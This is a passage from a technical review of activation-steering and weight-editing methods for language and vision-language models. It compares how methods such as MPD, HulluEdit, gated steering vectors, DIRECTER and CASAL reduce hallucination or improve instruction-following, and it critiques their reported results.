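Shen and colleagues argue that this effect is negligible, because the truth differences lose only about K ÷ d of their squared size in a space of d dimensions. But their best setting was K = 64, and each head in this model has 128 dimensions, so the formula gives a loss of one half. The formula also assumes that the truth and style directions are unrelated, but the method exists because they overlap in these heads.

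With the Chinese style, 50.0% of answers to a translated TruthfulQA were both true and informative, compared with 31.9% when the method added both vectors without separating the subspaces. Most of the scores are multiples of 1/72, which suggests about 72 test questions and a difference of 13 answers. Without any edit (K = 0), the figure was 68.1%, so changing the style still made answers considerably worse. The main experiments measure style, fluency and preserved meaning, but not whether the model follows length or format constraints. They also don't include a baseline that asks for the style in the prompt.

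### Editing only some of the weights

Nullu deletes a hallucination subspace from the feed-forward weights, changing whole matrices. Zhu, Fang and colleagues change only the neurons whose weight vectors align best with the hallucination directions (*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation*, 2026).

The MPD method runs accurate and false captions for the same images through the model. It keeps only the part of the false captions' activations that lies outside the main subspace of the accurate ones, which should prevent the edit from removing ordinary meaning. As written, though, the formula projects across examples rather than activation coordinates, which would not have the intended effect. MPD then ranks the neurons in each edited layer by their average cosine similarity to the remaining part and projects that part out of the top 6,000.

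A feed-forward block in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 11,008 neurons, so the edit still changes more than half of them. Fewer might be enough, since editing 1,000 per layer reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object to 14.5%, close to the 13.1% from the best setting, which edited 5,000. Editing 1,000 random neurons would show whether the ranking matters.

In the main comparison, MPD lowered the rate from 20.4% to 12.8%, compared with 15.2% for Nullu, although part of the drop may again come from beam search. MPD doesn't seem to lower the rate by making captions less complete. On AMBER, another captioning test, LLaVA-1.5's captions covered 50.5% of the annotated objects before the edit and 51.2% after it. MiniGPT-4's coverage went from 65.2% to 63.2%.

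The title's claim of no degradation is too strong. On MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers about images from 0 to 6, LLaVA-1.5's average fell from 2.26 to 1.57, and MiniGPT-4's hallucination rate rose from 71% to 79%. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe MPD's scores as the highest for all three models. Their closest test of instruction-following is LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended requests on which GPT-4V rated the edited LLaVA-1.5 higher for accuracy (6.39 compared with 5.59 out of 10) and detail (5.52 compared with 4.72). Zhu and colleagues don't test checkable constraints or compare MPD with prompting.

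### Editing only part of the activation

Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *HulluEdit*, split the activation in the last layer of a vision-language model into three perpendicular parts. The evidence part, E, lies in a subspace built from the image tokens, with more weight on those that resemble the current activation. The text part, T, lies in a subspace built from recent text tokens after removing any overlap with the evidence. R is everything else. The edit is

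h′ = E + T ÷ (1 + λ₁ + λ₂) + R ÷ (1 + λ₁)

where λ₁ is larger when the evidence part is a small share of the activation, and λ₂ is larger when the text part is a large share. If the three parts have lengths 2, 1 and 2, with λ₁ = 0.25 and λ₂ = 0.75, their new lengths are 2, 0.5 and 1.6.

This guarantees that the edit leaves the evidence part unchanged, but in a 7-billion-parameter model that part covers only 8 of 4,096 dimensions. The user's instruction is probably represented mostly in the two parts that the edit shrinks. The text part is a particular concern. If the model has been writing a numbered list in Spanish, the main directions of its recent text may well represent Spanish and lists, and the edit would weaken those directions most. The model also rescales its activation before predicting a token, so shrinking everything except the evidence part has much the same effect as amplifying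 the evidence part.

On POPE, HulluEdit raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 87.8% to 90.4% when the absent objects were chosen at random, and from 82.5% to 87.5% when they were common objects. Lin and colleagues also report that the model kept its general abilities on MME. Both tests use yes-or-no questions, so neither would reveal damage to the format or language of longer answers. The paper compares HulluEdit with decoding and editing methods, but not with prompting.

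### Applying the edit only at some tokens

HulluEdit also has a gate that leaves the activation unchanged if the evidence part is large enough and the text part is small enough. Simpler gates, such as a cap on the component along v, use the current activation to set the strength of a fixed vector.

A-PSR, the trained edit in the SteerScope comparison, uses learned gates of this kind at every layer. It comes from *Steer Like the LLM*, in which Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how an instruction in the prompt changes a model's activations. The change was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas a fixed vector adds the same change at every token. They therefore trained both a direction and a gate, either to reproduce the changes made by the prompt or to make the prompted response more likely.

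They did not steer against hallucination, and in one test they steered towards it. Their IFEval results are still useful, because the edit is meant to make the model follow the instruction. The next table gives the percentage of format instructions that each model followed, for single-layer edits trained on the prompted responses. In the first three columns, the prompt does not include the instruction.

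| Model | No edit | Fixed vector | Gated vector | Prompt | Prompt and gated vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9 | 11.6 | 62.8 | 72.5 | 89.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 10.6 | 10.7 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 6.8 | 19.0 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 11.4 | 13.4 | 66.1 | 85.7 | 93.1 |

The gate made a large difference when the edit acted on one layer. Heyman and Vandeputte did not tune the strength of the gated or the fixed vector, which may have put the fixed one at a disadvantage. Fixed vectors at every layer reached 37% to 69%. Prompting alone beat the gated vector on three of the four models, but the two together did better than either alone. The combination lowered coherence by 6 points on Mistral and by 0.2 to 4.1 points on the other models.

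These results suggest that running a second, gated vector for the user's format alongside an edit against hallucination could repair the edit's side effects, though the experiments don't combine the two.

A gated edit can still harm instruction-following. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, CAST lowered IFBench accuracy from 26.2% to 18.2%, even though it edits only when the input meets a condition. Small error rates also add up over long answers. If a gate wrongly activates on 2% of tokens, a 500-token answer receives about 10 unnecessary edits, and one misplaced token can make JSON invalid.

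### Rejecting implausible steps

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, check an edit's effect on each token instead of predicting where it will help. Their method, DIRECTER, steers the model towards the user's instruction by multiplying the cached keys of the instruction's tokens by 100, which strongly changes how much attention those tokens receive.

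At each step, DIRECTER computes the model's next-token probabilities without steering and then with steering. It accepts the steered prediction only if the steered top token's unsteered probability is at least half that of the unsteered top token. Otherwise, it halves the number of steered layers, keeping the most influential ones, and tries again. If no steered layers are left, the model uses its unsteered prediction.

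On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised strict IFEval accuracy per prompt from 73.5% to 78.8%. The best prompting method, which puts asterisks around the instruction, reached 75.3%. DIRECTER also did well on maths problems with a required output format:

| Method | Correct format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 98.9% | 87.1% |
| PASTA, tuned | 98.9% | 62.7% |
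| DIRECTER | 99.1% | 86.9% |

PASTA, an earlier method that suppresses attention to everything except the instruction, made the model better at following the format but worse at the maths. DIRECTER avoided this loss, but so did worked examples, which need no access to the model's internals. On IFEval, GPT-4o-mini rated responses as achieving the main goal of the request 84.8% of the time without steering, 91.7% with DIRECTER and at most 87.6% with prompting. The model generated text about 16% more slowly with DIRECTER.

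The filter also improved PASTA and another attention-steering method, SpotLight, so it might work for edits against hallucination, though Kang and Kim didn't test this. It should protect strict formats well. If the normal model gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.98, no other token can reach the required 0.49, so the edit can't displace the bracket.

But the same rule would block many corrections. Suppose a model gives a common misconception a probability of 0.90 and the right answer 0.05. An edit that makes the right answer the most likely one fails the test, because 0.05 is less than 0.45. The filter would mostly allow corrections where the probabilities were already close, so confident errors would remain. The filter also checks only one token at a time, so an answer can exceed a word limit even if each word is plausible.

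### Training the edit into the weights

*Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) describes contrastive activation steering for amortized learning (CASAL), which trains a small part of the network once to approximate the effect of steering, so the model doesn't need to be steered each time it answers. CASAL greatly reduced hallucination with far fewer training examples than LoRA fine-tuning and less than a thirtieth of the computing power.

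Hallucination tended to fall more when training further separated the activations for questions the model can answer from those for questions it can't. That separation could let a model decline only the questions it would get wrong. But these comparisons measure only hallucination and the cost of training, so they don't show whether the trained model still keeps to a word limit or a format.

Moving an edit into the weights doesn't protect other abilities unless something in the training preserves them. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, LoRA lowered IFBench accuracy from 26.2% to 16.8% and raised the TruthfulQA score by less than half as much as SKOP did. LoRA's side effects also grew with the amount of training data.

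Mahmoud and colleagues used gradient projection to protect refusal. The same method might protect instruction-following, if researchers can find the features that matter for it. Researchers could also mix ordinary instructions into the training data and penalize any change in the model's responses to them. This would protect only the kinds of instruction in the mix. A trained change to the weights also stays active on every prompt, unlike a gated vector.
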